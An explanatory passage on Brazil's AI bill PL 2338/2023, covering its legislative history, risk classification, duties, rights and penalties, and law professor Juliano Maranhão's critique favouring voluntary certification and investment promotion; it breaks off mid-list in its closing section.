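# Juliano Maranhão on Brazil's artificial intelligence bill, PL 2338/2023, and its risk-based approach

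## What does PL 2338/2023 require, and what part did Maranhão have in it?

PL 2338/2023 (PL is short for *projeto de lei*, or "bill") would regulate the development and use of artificial intelligence in Brazil. It sorts AI systems by the risk their use poses to people's rights, prohibits a handful of uses, and attaches duties to a longer list of permitted uses. The Federal Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, in March 2025.

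Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, sat on the commission that wrote the first draft of PL 2338/2023. He later criticised the bill's approach. His other affiliations include Lawgorithm (a Brazilian association for research on AI and law), the policy institute Legal Grounds, and the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law.

### From PL 21/2020 to the Senate vote

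The Chamber had already passed a much shorter bill, PL 21/2020. According to Senator Eduardo Gomes's summary, its ten articles define AI, state aims and principles, and give guidelines to public authorities. When the bill reached the Senate, Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco appointed a Commission of Jurists in 2022 to write a replacement for it and for two Senate bills on the same subject.

Senado Federal's *Pauta da 18ª Reunião* (2024), the papers for a later committee hearing, gives the Commission's history. It worked from 30 March to 7 December 2022 under Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, with the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes as rapporteur, responsible for writing the report. It heard 54 speakers in twelve public hearings, received 103 written submissions and produced a report of more than nine hundred pages, including a draft bill. Senado Federal's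 *Ata da 4ª Reunião* (2022), the minutes of 12 May 2022, lists Maranhão as a member and as moderator of a panel on what makes an AI system reliable: safety, accuracy, transparency, traceability and monitoring. There is no known record of which articles, if any, he drafted.

Pacheco introduced the bill in his own name on 3 May 2023, the date given in *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. According to the committee papers, he adopted the Commission's draft "in large measure". Maranhão's share in the authorship therefore belongs to the 2023 text. A temporary Senate committee on AI, set up in August 2023 with Gomes as rapporteur, rewrote that text, and the version the Senate passed nineteen months after the bill was introduced differs from it on many points. The committee heard 83 speakers in the autumn of 2023 and held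 more hearings in 2024. Maranhão was listed to speak by video link on 2 July 2024.

The committee approved Gomes's rewrite on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate approved it five days later. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs* reported that the Senate vote was symbolic, with no formal count. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists four senators against: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. In the same vote, the Senate archived PL 21/2020.

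The bill's article numbers changed between the 2023 original and the Senate's text. Those cited here for the original come from Pacheco (2023), *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, and those for the Senate's text come from the consolidated version that Gomes submitted on 3 December 2024 in *Complementação de Voto*. The committee then accepted one more amendment, which reserves the regulation of online content for a separate law, and the plenary reworded article 44. These later changes did not affect the main article numbers. *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, a brief by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 civil-society organisations, quotes articles 12, 13 and 14 under the same numbers from the text that went to the Chamber.

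### How the Senate's text sorts systems by risk

The bill places duties on three kinds of actor, defined in article 4. A developer builds an AI system or commissions one, a distributor passes it on, and a deployer (*aplicador*) uses it in its own name or for its own benefit. Article 1 exempts private non-commercial use, systems used only for national defence, research and testing before a system reaches the market, and services that only store or carry data.

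Article 12 gives companies the option of beginning with a preliminary assessment, a simplified self-assessment that places the system in a risk class. Gomes explained in his report that the committee had changed this step from an obligation to a good practice out of respect for economic freedom. Carrying out the assessment should count in a company's favour if the authorities later penalise it, and may give it priority when it seeks a conformity assessment.

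The duties on high-risk systems depend on what a system does, even if nobody assessed it beforehand, and the authorities can reclassify a system after hearing the company. A firm that skips the preliminary assessment avoids some paperwork but risks misclassifying its system. A sector regulator can also demand an assessment, and article 29 requires developers of general-purpose and generative AI to make one in every case. The drafting is slightly inconsistent, because article 25 requires developers of high-risk systems to share their preliminary assessments with the regulator, even though some may not have made one.

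**Excessive risk.** Article 13 prohibits the development, implementation and use of systems:

- with the purpose of inducing people to behave in ways that harm health, safety or other fundamental rights, or of exploiting their vulnerabilities to that end;
- with the purpose of judging from someone's personality, characteristics or past behaviour how likely that person is to commit a crime;
- with the purpose of making possible the production or spread of child sexual abuse material;
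- by which public authorities give people a universal score for their social behaviour or personality and use it, illegitimately or disproportionately, to control access to goods, services and public policies;
- that serve as autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention;
- that identify people remotely by their biometric features, in real time, in places open to the public.

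The ban on autonomous weapons does not cover systems for national defence, which article 1 excludes from the law. The ban on live biometric identification, which in practice mostly means facial recognition, has four groups of exceptions. Police may use it in a criminal investigation with a judge's prior authorisation if there is reasonable evidence against someone, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not a minor one. They may use it to look for victims and missing people, or where there is a grave and imminent threat to life or physical safety. They may use it when they catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, if they inform a judge at once. They may also use it to recapture fugitives and to carry out arrest warrants and other restrictive measures that a court has ordered. Any such use must be proportionate and strictly necessary,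 and the responsible official must review the algorithm's match.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede argues that these exceptions legalise much of what Brazilian police forces already do. It also objects to the words "with the purpose of" in the first three prohibitions, because intent is hard to prove and a tool that can generate abuse material would escape the ban unless it was built for that purpose. The second objection has some force, but paragraph 1 of article 13 partly answers it by requiring developers to take measures to stop others from using their systems for any prohibited purpose.

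**High risk.** Article 14 has twelve entries, each describing a purpose or a context of use:

- safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as water, electricity and traffic control
- selection and assessment of students
- recruitment and the management of workers
- access to essential public and private services
- triage of emergency calls
- help to judges in establishing facts and applying the law
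- autonomous vehicles in public spaces
- medical diagnosis and procedures
- police analysis of large datasets for behavioural patterns
- investigations by administrative authorities, including the prediction of offences from profiles
- emotion recognition
- border control

Several entries apply only where there is a "relevant risk" to people's physical integrity. The article also excludes any system that performs a narrow processing task, or that works as an intermediate technology without influencing the outcome. Article 14 classifies predicting offences from profiles as high risk when an administrative authority does it in an investigation, while article 13 prohibits systems whose purpose is to assess a person's risk of offending. The boundary between the two provisions is unclear, and regulators would have to set it.

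The high-risk list is open, so regulators can add new uses under article 15. They must weigh the probability and severity of harm and rely on at least one of eleven criteria, including the reversibility of the damage, the effect on vulnerable groups, and the risk to the integrity of information and the democratic process. Article 16 requires public participation and a regulatory impact analysis before a use is added, as well as a hearing for the affected industries and a transition period. Sector regulators draw up the detailed lists, which can also name uses that are not high risk. A company that disputes its classification can petition the regulators. Gomes defended the open list, arguing that a closed one would become outdated and give an unfair advantage to anyone who deployed a dangerous system legislators had not anticipated.

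### What a high-risk system requires

Article 17 requires every developer, distributor and deployer to keep systems secure and respect the rights of affected persons. Article 18 adds duties for high-risk systems, divided by role. The deployer must document the relevant stages of the system's life, the tests of its reliability and safety, and the degree of human supervision behind its results. It must also monitor the results for accuracy and unlawful discrimination. The developer must record its governance measures, give the deployer the information it needs, log the system's operation, and run safety tests. Both must take steps against discriminatory bias and make the results interpretable, as far as trade secrets allow. Throughout, they must make "reasonable efforts" in line with the state of the art, and sector regulators can relax or waive the obligations.

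The bill also requires an algorithmic impact assessment (articles 25 to 28), which must cover the system's risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures that reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. Regulators set the rest of the method. The developer or deployer that puts the system on the market carries out the assessment, each to the extent of its role. It must do this before launch and keep the assessment up to date while the system is in use, at least whenever the system changes significantly. A company that must also prepare a data protection impact report can do the two together.

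The assessment's conclusions are public, except for trade secrets, and go into a public database of high-risk AI (article 44). If an unexpected and relevant risk to people's rights becomes known after launch, the company must notify the sector regulator and the other firms in the supply chain immediately and, where necessary, the people affected. The rule is stricter for public bodies, which must stop using the system if the assessment identifies risks they cannot eliminate or substantially mitigate (article 23).

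### Rights, penalties and regulators

The bill gives two sets of rights to affected persons, meaning anyone an AI system affects directly or indirectly. Article 5 applies to every system, whatever its level of risk, and gives people the right to know that they are interacting with AI, the right to privacy and data protection, and the right not to suffer unlawful discrimination. Article 6 covers only high-risk systems and adds the right to an explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction, the right to contest it, and the right to have a human review it. The explanation must be free, in plain language and given within a reasonable time. Article 6 makes the right to human review depend on context, risk and the state of the art. Article 8 lifts the related requirement of human supervision where it would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, provided that the company finds an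 effective alternative.

The penalties in Article 50 range from a warning to a fine of up to R$50 million per infraction or 2 percent of the gross revenue of the company's group in Brazil. The authorities can also publicise the infraction, permanently suspend the system, or forbid the company to process particular databases. For a prohibited system, the company must receive at least a fine and must also suspend its activities in part or in full.

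The National System for AI Regulation and Governance, or SIA, enforces the bill (articles 45 to 49). The ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, coordinates the system, issues general rules, for example on how to conduct impact assessments, and can audit high-risk systems. Each sector's existing regulators write and enforce the specific rules for their field, and they are not subordinate to the ANPD. Where a field has no regulator, the ANPD writes and enforces the rules itself (article 47). The SIA also includes a standing council for regulatory cooperation and a committee of experts and scientists.

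### What changed after the 2023 original

| Point | 2023 original | Senate's text, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Compulsory for every system (art. 13) | Optional, except for general-purpose and generative AI (arts. 12, 29) |
| Predicting whether a person will offend | High risk (art. 17) | Prohibited, with the overlap in art. 14 (art. 13) |
| Live biometric identification in public places | For public security, only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation, in three situations (art. 15) | Prohibited with four groups of exceptions, and no further law necessary (art. 13) |
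| High-risk list | Fourteen entries, including credit scoring (art. 17) | Twelve entries, without credit scoring (art. 14) |
| Power to extend the lists | One authority, for both prohibited and high-risk uses (art. 18) | The SIA, for high-risk uses (arts. 15–16) |
| Impact assessment | Professionals with functional independence, four stages, nine compulsory items (arts. 23–24) | No independence requirement, a short minimum content, the rest left to regulators (arts. 25–26) |
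| Right to an explanation | Any AI system, within fifteen days, renewable once (art. 8) | High-risk systems, within a reasonable time (arts. 6–7) |
| Liability for damage | Strict, meaning without proof of fault, for high and excessive risk (art. 27) | The ordinary rules of the Civil Code and the Consumer Code (arts. 35–36) |
| Regulator | One central authority, for the government to name (arts. 32–33) | ANPD as coordinator of the SIA (art. 45) |

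Most of these changes make the bill less demanding for companies, but it now also prohibits autonomous weapons and tools for child abuse material, neither of which was on the original's list of prohibitions. An intermediate draft classed the systems that recommend and distribute content on internet platforms as high risk. Gomes removed them from that category in December 2024, calling the entry too generic and citing freedom of expression.

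The law firm Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024) describes the bill as modelled on the European Union's AI Act, which also prohibits some uses of AI and imposes duties on those it lists as high-risk. Both high-risk lists include recruitment. The European list also includes credit scoring of individuals, which is no longer on the Brazilian list.

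### A hiring tool and a chatbot

Suppose a retail chain buys a tool, built on a large language model, that scores job applications and passes the best twenty to the personnel department. The tool is high risk because Article 14 lists the recruitment, screening, filtering and evaluation of candidates. The exclusion for narrow tasks does not apply, because the score influences who gets an interview. It would cover software that only converted the applications into a common format.

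The vendor is the developer and the chain is the deployer. Neither has to make a preliminary assessment, though the company behind the language model does. Before the tool goes into service, each must do an impact assessment for its own part. This would cover, for instance, whether the scores put older applicants or women at a disadvantage, what the two firms have done about it, and whether those measures work. The chain then has to monitor the results for discrimination and document how far its staff supervise them. If the government's list of sector regulators includes none for recruitment, both firms answer to the ANPD.

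A rejected applicant can ask why the tool scored her low, contest the result and request that a person review it. If the chain ignores her, she can complain to the regulator or go to court, alone or as part of a collective action (article 11).

Now suppose the same chain uses the same language model for a chatbot that answers customers' questions about deliveries. Article 14 does not cover this use. The chain must use standard icons to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine, and it must respect data protection and the ban on discrimination. The system must be secure, and the text it generates must carry a marker of its origin (article 19). The bill does not require an impact assessment or give customers a right to an explanation of the chatbot's answers. Under the original 2023 text, the supplier would still have had to assess and document the chatbot's risk class, and customers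 could have asked for an explanation of any decision or recommendation it made.

The chatbot loses this lighter treatment if the chain reconfigures it to interview and rank job applicants. That use is high risk, and because the chain has changed the system's purpose, article 18 treats the chain as the developer.

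## Why does Maranhão object to the bill's way of managing risk, and what does he propose instead?

Maranhão objects mainly to the kind of law the bill is, and less to its particular duties. In his view, it follows an old pattern in which the state imposes rules from outside and punishes those who break them. He would prefer a private certificate that companies choose to seek and the state validates. Maranhão (2024) sets out this view in *Estado, Direito e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, a set of eight slides for a Senate seminar on democracy and new technologies. The slides are mostly headings and questions, so the reader has to infer part of the reasoning.

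### Three habits inherited from the modern state

Maranhão starts from three "vices" (*vícios*) that he traces to the "modern state". Each is an assumption about how conduct "stops being optional", meaning how something people may do turns into something they must do:

- The state intervenes from outside.
- The law imposes normative expectations. These are expectations that people keep even when someone disappoints them: if a driver runs a red light, other drivers blame him and go on stopping at red.
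- The purpose is to protect rights and other legal positions that belong to individuals.

He puts a question mark after each assumption and offers a counterexample.

Maranhão disputes the idea that binding rules come only from the state. He points to new forms of contract in international markets, national and global certification schemes, international organisations, and the terms of use of digital platforms, some of which have oversight boards. A Brazilian software firm, for example, may well have to meet a foreign client's security standard long before any Brazilian regulator requires one. But courts still enforce most contracts, and the large platforms' terms come mainly from foreign companies. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025), defending the bill, describe regulating and developing AI as an urgent exercise of sovereignty, and on that view private rules are a reason for Brazil to write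 some of its own.

Maranhão's counterexample for normative expectations is a pair of Supreme Court cases, ADPF 403 and ADI 5527, on whether judges may order WhatsApp blocked. Brazilian judges had blocked the service several times in 2015 and 2016, in disputes over user data that investigators wanted and the company said it could not supply. Maranhão gives only the case numbers, the issue and a reference to an article he published in the newspaper *Valor* in May 2020. He most likely means that a court can go on expecting a company to hand over a message, and punish it for failing, but this achieves nothing if the software is designed so that only the users' phones hold the key.

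The example is awkward, though, because Justice Fachin (2023) reasons from norms and individual rights, a habit Maranhão wants lawyers to question. His opinion on suspending WhatsApp starts from the premises that digital rights are fundamental rights and that free expression has prima facie priority. The dispute shows that technology can defeat a court order, but it doesn't show that law would do better without normative expectations.

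Maranhão uses copyright as his example of individual rights. He quotes the line "independent journalism is vital to our democracy" from the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, and cites his own January 2024 article on the case in the legal news outlet *Jota*. The newspaper sues as the owner of its articles, yet it appeals to an interest that everyone has in a working press. A right that each owner enforces separately may be a poor tool for protecting that interest. This reading fits his later proposal to pay authors collectively, which he makes in *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais*, slides for a 2025 hearing in the Chamber.

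Copyright is a favourable case for him because the loss is spread over a whole profession. Laura Schertel Mendes, the Commission's rapporteur, used very different examples at a Senate hearing on 17 October 2023, transcribed in Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). She cited a survey by the researcher Pablo Nunes in which 90 percent of the people arrested in Brazil through facial recognition were Black. The figure doesn't measure how many of the arrests were mistaken, but her argument doesn't depend on that. She said that AI systems fail, as their makers do, and that the law must provide ways to correct errors that can affect people immensely. Someone arrested because of a false match needs a right that she can use herself, because a collective fund would do little to help her.

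### The bill as a "traditional model"

Maranhão describes the bill in one long sentence under the heading "traditional model". Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The traditional way to regulate is to make conduct compulsory from outside, through norms, for the sake of individual rights.
2. The bill imposes rules of risk management from outside, on all sectors.
3. It does so in the name of a list of rights that "affected persons" hold against suppliers and operators of AI.
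4. It threatens those who disobey with sanctions.
5. So the bill is a traditional regulation.
6. Traditional regulation is a poor way to make companies manage risk responsibly.
7. So Brazil should look for another way.

Steps 2 to 5 are on the slide, and step 1 restates the three habits. Step 6 is a reconstruction. What Maranhão writes is a question: how can one generate "commitment" to responsible practices of risk management? (He also asks what strategy Brazil has for entering the AI market, which is a separate complaint.)

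The disagreement is over step 6. Almost any statute with duties and fines is traditional in this sense, including the Consumer Code and Brazil's data protection law, so the label alone isn't a criticism. It becomes one if companies under threat of sanction fill in the forms and go on building the same systems. That is a plausible worry about any compliance regime, and a seal that a company wants might change its behaviour more than a required report. But Maranhão offers no evidence for this.

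Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede made the opposite case on 2 July 2024, at a hearing where Maranhão also testified. According to Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), she recalled that critics of the Consumer Code had predicted in the early 1990s that it would hold the country back. She said that consumers now face far fewer defective products and that Brazil did not fall behind, but she gave no figures either. Still, the Consumer Code is a fair precedent because it is external and cross-sectoral, grants many individual rights and is backed by penalties.

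Maranhão's description fits the original 2023 bill better than the Senate's later text. "Suppliers and operators" are the original's terms, while the Senate's text uses developers, distributors and deployers. The Senate's text also gives companies and sector regulators more discretion. "Imposition from outside" still applies, because the cross-sector rules, the rights and the fines remain, but it describes the later text less completely.

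Thiago Sombra, a law professor at the University of Brasília and another member of the Commission, thought it incomplete even in 2023. At the October hearing he called the bill a model of co-regulation, in which the law sets rights and parameters and leaves private companies room to develop the rest. His main example was the algorithmic impact assessment, which he described as a company's own judgement about the products it puts on the market. Sombra, Mendes and Bioni all spoke before Maranhão's seminar, so none of them was responding to his slides. Sombra's point applies better to the Senate's text than to the original he was defending, which regulated the assessment much more tightly.

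Sombra could also have noted that the bill already provides for private rules with state approval, the core of Maranhão's alternative. Article 30 of the 2023 original lets companies write codes of good practice, alone or through associations. The authority may review and approve a code, and must count voluntary adherence in a company's favour when setting a penalty. The Senate's text keeps such codes and also lets companies form non-profit associations to regulate themselves, within the limits of the law. Its article 34 deals with accreditation and certification. Maranhão would remove the compulsory rules that underlie the private ones.

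Bruno Bioni, a Commission member and the founding director of the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, defended that layer at the same hearing. He argued against the view that Brazil needs only a law of general principles. A principle of non-discrimination, he said, would achieve nothing without rights to explanation and transparency, or without impact assessments, to put it into practice. This is a good reply to those who want principles alone, but it applies less directly to Maranhão, because certifiers also need procedures. They can't award a seal for "responsible" AI without deciding what to test and what counts as a pass. The two men differ over who should write the procedures and whether a company may ignore them.

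Bioni also addressed the complaint that one set of rules covers every sector. He argued that a coordinating authority does not compete with decentralised regulation. In his view, an authority that sees the whole field should set minimum standards, including basic duties of information, and each sector can then build on them to suit its circumstances. The SIA broadly follows that design. The Senate's text therefore addresses much of Maranhão's objection if he is worried that uniform rules ignore differences between banking and medicine, but not if he objects to any compulsory minimum.

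### Risk lists, prohibitions, impact assessment and the authority

Maranhão says almost nothing about these four parts of the bill in his slides or his two appearances before the Senate AI committee. He doesn't say which uses should count as high risk or whether the list should be open, and he doesn't support or oppose any of the prohibitions. Nor does he comment on how companies should carry out impact assessments or on the choice of the ANPD. The closest he comes is the general phrase about imposing risk-management rules from outside. His 2025 slides for the Chamber don't address any of the four parts.

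In testimony in October 2023, Maranhão reported that supporters of PL 21/2020 found PL 2338/2023 too detailed and feared that its governance rules would block investment, while supporters of the newer bill thought PL 21/2020 too vague to give investors legal certainty. He took neither side and said that the two bills should complement each other. He also wanted to expand the newer bill's provisions on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. In July 2024 he said that regulating AI was "not only" a matter of restrictions and governance mechanisms, which suggests that he accepted some of both. The official transcript of that appearance has several gaps where his connection failed, so a topic's absence from it is only weak evidence that he didn't discuss it.

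Other speakers did criticize these provisions, and some of their arguments resemble his. Senator Marcos Pontes, who chaired many of the hearings, wanted a shorter law based on principles. In his version, a committee would score risks by probability and impact and revise the scores periodically, because a high-risk use may later become low risk. According to Senado Federal's *17ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), the lawyer Patricia Peck warned that a system might be reclassified years after a company had invested in it, bringing new costs or even a ban. The Senate's final text allows regulators to extend only the high-risk list, which removes much of the danger of a ban. Bioni regarded reclassification as a strength. He thought it would make the future authority harder for any one interest to capture, because the process must involve industry,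 civil society and academics.

The closest parallel to Maranhão's complaint about rights came from Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association based in Washington. In Senado Federal's *Ata da 22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), she proposed deleting articles 5 and 6, which contain the rights of affected persons, and relying on the duties for high-risk systems in article 18. She said that honouring some of the rights might require companies to collect more personal data, which would create a privacy problem. Her proposal differs from a voluntary seal because it would have kept the duties for high-risk systems compulsory.

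### Voluntary certification and the responsible-AI seal

Maranhão presents his alternative on one slide. He proposes "private and voluntary certification validated by the State", with a seal for responsible AI, alongside promotion rules meant to increase investment. He does not specify who would certify, what they would test, how long a seal would last or who could withdraw it.

He titles the slide "Alternative or preparatory regulation for the Brazilian market", which leaves open whether the seal would replace the bill's compulsory duties or come before them. If it came first, companies would have time to learn how to document and test their systems, and the country would have time to train people who can check them. This preparatory version is much easier to defend because, although people would have less protection for a few years, the later law could draw on methods that had already worked.

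The retail chain's tool for scoring job applications is high risk under the bill. Under one plausible version of Maranhão's scheme, a private body would first write a standard for hiring software, and a public authority would check the standard and the body's competence. The vendor would then decide whether to apply for certification. If it did, the certifier might run matched applications through the tool to see whether the scores changed with the applicant's sex or age, inspect the vendor's records, and ask how the chain's staff would use the results. A vendor that passed could put the seal on its product, and the chain could choose that product over a competitor's.

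This approach gives the vendor a commercial reason to do well on the test, beyond avoiding a fine, which is presumably what Maranhão means by commitment. Private standards can also be quick to write. Marcos Ferrari, who heads Conexis, the association of Brazil's telecoms operators, told the July 2024 hearing that his sector completes a self-regulatory rule in about four months, while some rules from regulatory agencies take over two years to approve. But he also pointed out that telecoms is already heavily regulated. His experience is therefore better evidence for private rules that work alongside public ones, as the bill allows, than for private rules on their own.

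A vendor whose hiring tool marks down women has little reason to apply for voluntary certification, because it would either fail or have to pay to fix the tool. Customers in some markets would hold the lack of a seal against the vendor, but the customer here is the retail chain, and the person at risk is the applicant, who didn't choose the tool and may not know it exists. The chain might care about bias, out of principle or fear of scandal, or it might only want a cheap shortlist. Voluntary certification is therefore likely to work best where the buyer would suffer from a bad system, and worst in cases like hiring, where someone else would. Guedes told the same hearing that private codes of conduct were no longer enough to prevent the harm AI was already doing.

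The state could strengthen the incentive by buying only certified systems. Maranhão has called for more flexible public procurement of AI, though he does not connect it with the seal. Such a rule would not cover a private retailer's hiring tool. Requiring employers to use only certified tools would cover it, but certification would then no longer be voluntary.

Maranhão does not estimate the cost of certification, and the figures in the Brazilian debate concern compulsory rules. Jean Paul Neumann of Assespro, a federation of software companies, told the July hearing that governance could cost much more than the AI project itself, and that large firms could bear this more easily than small ones. Guedes cited the European Commission's study of its own AI Act, which expected 5 to 15 percent of systems to be high risk. For those systems, she said, the extra cost would be close to zero in sectors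 that already had similar obligations and 5 to 10 percent elsewhere, but she did not say what the percentage was of. Neumann's claim was a forecast and Guedes's figures came from Europe, so neither establishes what a Brazilian company would pay.

A seal has one clear cost advantage over the bill, because a small company can choose not to buy one. But a company that wants a seal must pay an outside body, whereas the Senate's text does not require independent assessors for the impact assessment. If large customers came to insist on the seal, small vendors would face the barrier that Neumann feared the law would create.

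Frequent updates raise the cost of certification further. In July 2024, Wagner Meira Júnior, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, objected to a ten-year guarantee in the draft because AI systems may change daily or faster, and nobody would know which version the guarantee covered. Certificates have the same problem. Either someone pays the certifier to return after every significant change, or the chain ends up using a tool that nobody has tested in its current form.

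**Remedies for those harmed.** The tool could have a seal and still reject a qualified woman because it learned from the chain's past preference for men. Mendes gave nearly the same example in 2023, citing an Amazon recruitment system that discriminated by gender. The bill would let the applicant challenge the result. Maranhão's slides contain no complaint procedure, no compensation and no duty to review a decision. A certifier could require some of these for the seal, but the applicant could not demand them from a company that had never sought one.

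She could still rely on the general law. The data protection statute lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated means, including those that define their professional profile, although it does not require a human reviewer. She could also sue for discrimination, but to win she would need to show how the tool had treated her, and the vendor and the chain would hold that information. The seal might make her case harder, since both could cite it as evidence that they had taken reasonable care.

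## Why does he say the bill neglects investment?

Maranhão complains that the bill supervises AI but does little to help Brazil produce it. He spent most of both his appearances before the Senate AI committee on the promotion rules (*fomento*) that he proposed alongside the voluntary seal.

### October 2023: build models or only apply them?

On 17 October 2023 he spoke about foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, he said that independent developers had previously built specialised AI systems, but foundation models had turned AI into a supply chain, and a large model now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. He said Brazil had to decide whether to build such models and their infrastructure or only apply models built elsewhere.

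Maranhão argued that neither bill before the Senate had specific rules to remove the legal and institutional obstacles to investment. This was broadly fair. *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024), a committee report from the following June, describes article 7 of PL 21/2020 as guidelines for how federal, state and local government should use and promote AI. Such guidelines are much more general than a rule about money or contracts. Article 38 of PL 2338/2023 did cover regulatory sandboxes, which Maranhão acknowledged as a start.

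He also recalled that the Commission of Jurists had discussed promotion rules but left them out.

### July 2024: eleven measures cut to three

He was blunter on 2 July 2024, when he told the committee that he had pressed the Commission hard for a chapter on promotion and investment but had failed to get one. He also said the original bill had no promotion rules at all, a claim that overlooks the sandbox article he had credited nine months earlier.

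The Senado Federal's transcript has gaps, but his main criticism is intact. He said that after many people criticised the original version, a preliminary committee text included eleven measures to stimulate innovation, in article 50. The current version had cut these to three, in article 54, and basically offered only sandboxes, plus finance and technology for small and medium-sized companies. He thought helping such companies was very important but would not get Brazil into the global market. He also said that even the eleven measures were only guidelines, and he wanted rules that applied directly, or at least a deadline for the executive to regulate.

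### The supply chain and Brazil's openings

Maranhão described three stages in 2023 and added energy as a fourth in 2024:

1. **Energy.** Training and running large models takes a great deal of electricity.
2. **Data, expertise and computing power.** Someone has to collect and prepare the training data, hire the specialists and pay for the machines.
3. **Foundation models.** In 2023 he also counted fine-tuning here, which means training an existing model further for a particular field. His example was a language model adapted to legal documents.
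4. **Applications.** The retail chain's tool for scoring job applicants belongs here. Its vendor depends on the three earlier stages, and may have no Brazilian supplier at any of them.

He sees an opportunity for Brazil at the first stage as a global supplier of clean energy. Since electricity is hard to ship overseas, this would probably mean hosting data centres. He praised the draft's environmental rules and wanted Brazil to argue in international forums that AI should run on clean power, because such a requirement would favour Brazilian suppliers. So he doesn't object to a restriction that serves as industrial policy.

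At the second stage he pointed to the data that Brazil's digital public administration already holds, such as court records and the files of SUS, the public health system. These records could help train large models if the state invested in their quality. But many contain sensitive personal details, so developers could not simply start training on them.

He believes that at the third stage Brazil could lead the world in Portuguese-language models, and perhaps serve Spanish and other Latin languages too. He also called the country advanced in medicine and image analysis, though the surviving transcript contains no example. Medical diagnosis is on the bill's high-risk list, so a Brazilian company developing diagnostic tools could need both the investment he wants and the compliance work that industry fears.

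Maranhão largely assumes that a country that only applies AI will lose out. At the 2023 hearing, Thiago Sombra cited a study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institute, which found that AI could add up to 6.5 percent to Brazil's GDP. Sombra attributed the gain to using AI across the economy and did not say that the models had to be Brazilian. The case for building them therefore needs other reasons, such as keeping a larger share of the profits or depending less on foreign suppliers.

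### What he wants the law to do

His first remedy is more flexible public procurement. In 2023 he said that public bodies develop AI in-house because the contracting rules don't suit made-to-order systems. In 2024 he called the tendering rules anachronistic and said that the state bought very little AI. Sombra gave a more positive account, listing the federal audit court, the comptroller's office, the Federal Police and the National Council of Justice as bodies with several initiatives to contract for AI.

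Making it easier for the state to buy AI carries a risk that Maranhão doesn't mention in the surviving testimony. Bianca Berti of Transparência Brasil, a group that monitors public bodies, told the July hearing about its 2020 survey of AI tools in government, mainly at federal level. Nobody had considered possible bias during the development and use of 56 percent of the tools, and 47 percent had no measure of effectiveness. The figures are old, but they suggest that faster procurement should come with some testing, or the state will buy more unchecked tools.

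He would also direct two public funds towards AI. The National Fund for Scientific and Technological Development would pay for large projects in computing capacity, databases and specialist training. The Diffuse Rights Fund, which exists to repair harm to interests that many people share, such as consumer protection, would support AI for the public good. One possible use was to reduce the gap between what companies and their customers know. Maranhão said an earlier draft had earmarked both funds for AI but the new one had dropped the Diffuse Rights Fund, which he called a step backwards.

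His remaining remedies are partnerships. Companies and the state would jointly build large, high-quality databases and foundation models, and it would be easier for companies to invest in public universities. He said that cooperation between universities and industry was one of the keys to Germany's industrial development, and that Brazilian law limits such arrangements. He did not name the laws he would change.

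### Do the drafts support the eleven-to-three claim?

The drafts only partly support Maranhão's figures. The eleven is his own count of an earlier draft. The three is easier to check, because Gomes filed two reports in June 2024, each with a full draft of the bill. The draft of 7 June does have three guidelines for public support of AI, but in article 56. *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024), the second report, dated 18 June, has four, in article 57, and its article 54 deals with sandboxes and gives small companies priority access to them. Paula Guedes said at the July hearing that she was commenting on the 18 June text, so it was probably the current version when Maranhão spoke.

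The content is a bigger problem for his claim than the count. Under both June drafts, governments are to promote innovation through state contracts for innovative solutions and through public-private partnerships, both of which he had asked for. The drafts also call for investment in research that strengthens Brazil's technological autonomy and competitiveness. He mentions none of this in his summary of what was left.

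He was right, however, that these were only guidelines. Two days after he spoke, Gomes submitted a new text with the same four. It compares with his requests as follows:

| What Maranhão wanted | Committee text of 4 July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Flexible procurement | State contracts for innovative solutions, but no new procedure in the article (art. 57) |
| Public-private partnerships | Included, under the existing law of 2004 (art. 57) |
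| Company investment in universities | Investment in research, without a mechanism for company money (art. 57) |
| Funds for large projects | Finance for AI resources that small and medium-sized companies and research centres struggle to obtain (art. 57) |
| Better public data | Open, structured and secure release of data, as a guideline (art. 68) |
| Clean energy | Incentives for sustainable computing, with priority for renewable power (art. 57) |
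| Binding rules or a deadline | A general duty on all levels of government to promote AI, with no sum or deadline in the article (art. 57) |

Gomes replied to the concerns about promotion in the same document. He said the text as a whole balanced those concerns against the protection of rights, because it left out very prescriptive provisions, matched the weight of regulation to the risk, and included measures for innovation. This answers people who wanted lighter rules, but Maranhão was asking for money and changes to procurement law.

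The committee had a more ambitious proposal from Senator Marcos Pontes, whose substitute bill would have required the federal government to commit money to AI, create a programme for training and research, and set development targets. Gomes accepted parts of the substitute, but article 57 has no targets.

### What the Senate passed

The original bill's official summary mentions only the "use" of AI. The version that Gomes submitted in December 2024, and that the Senate passed with few changes, names development, *fomento*, and ethical and responsible use. Its promotion rules include:

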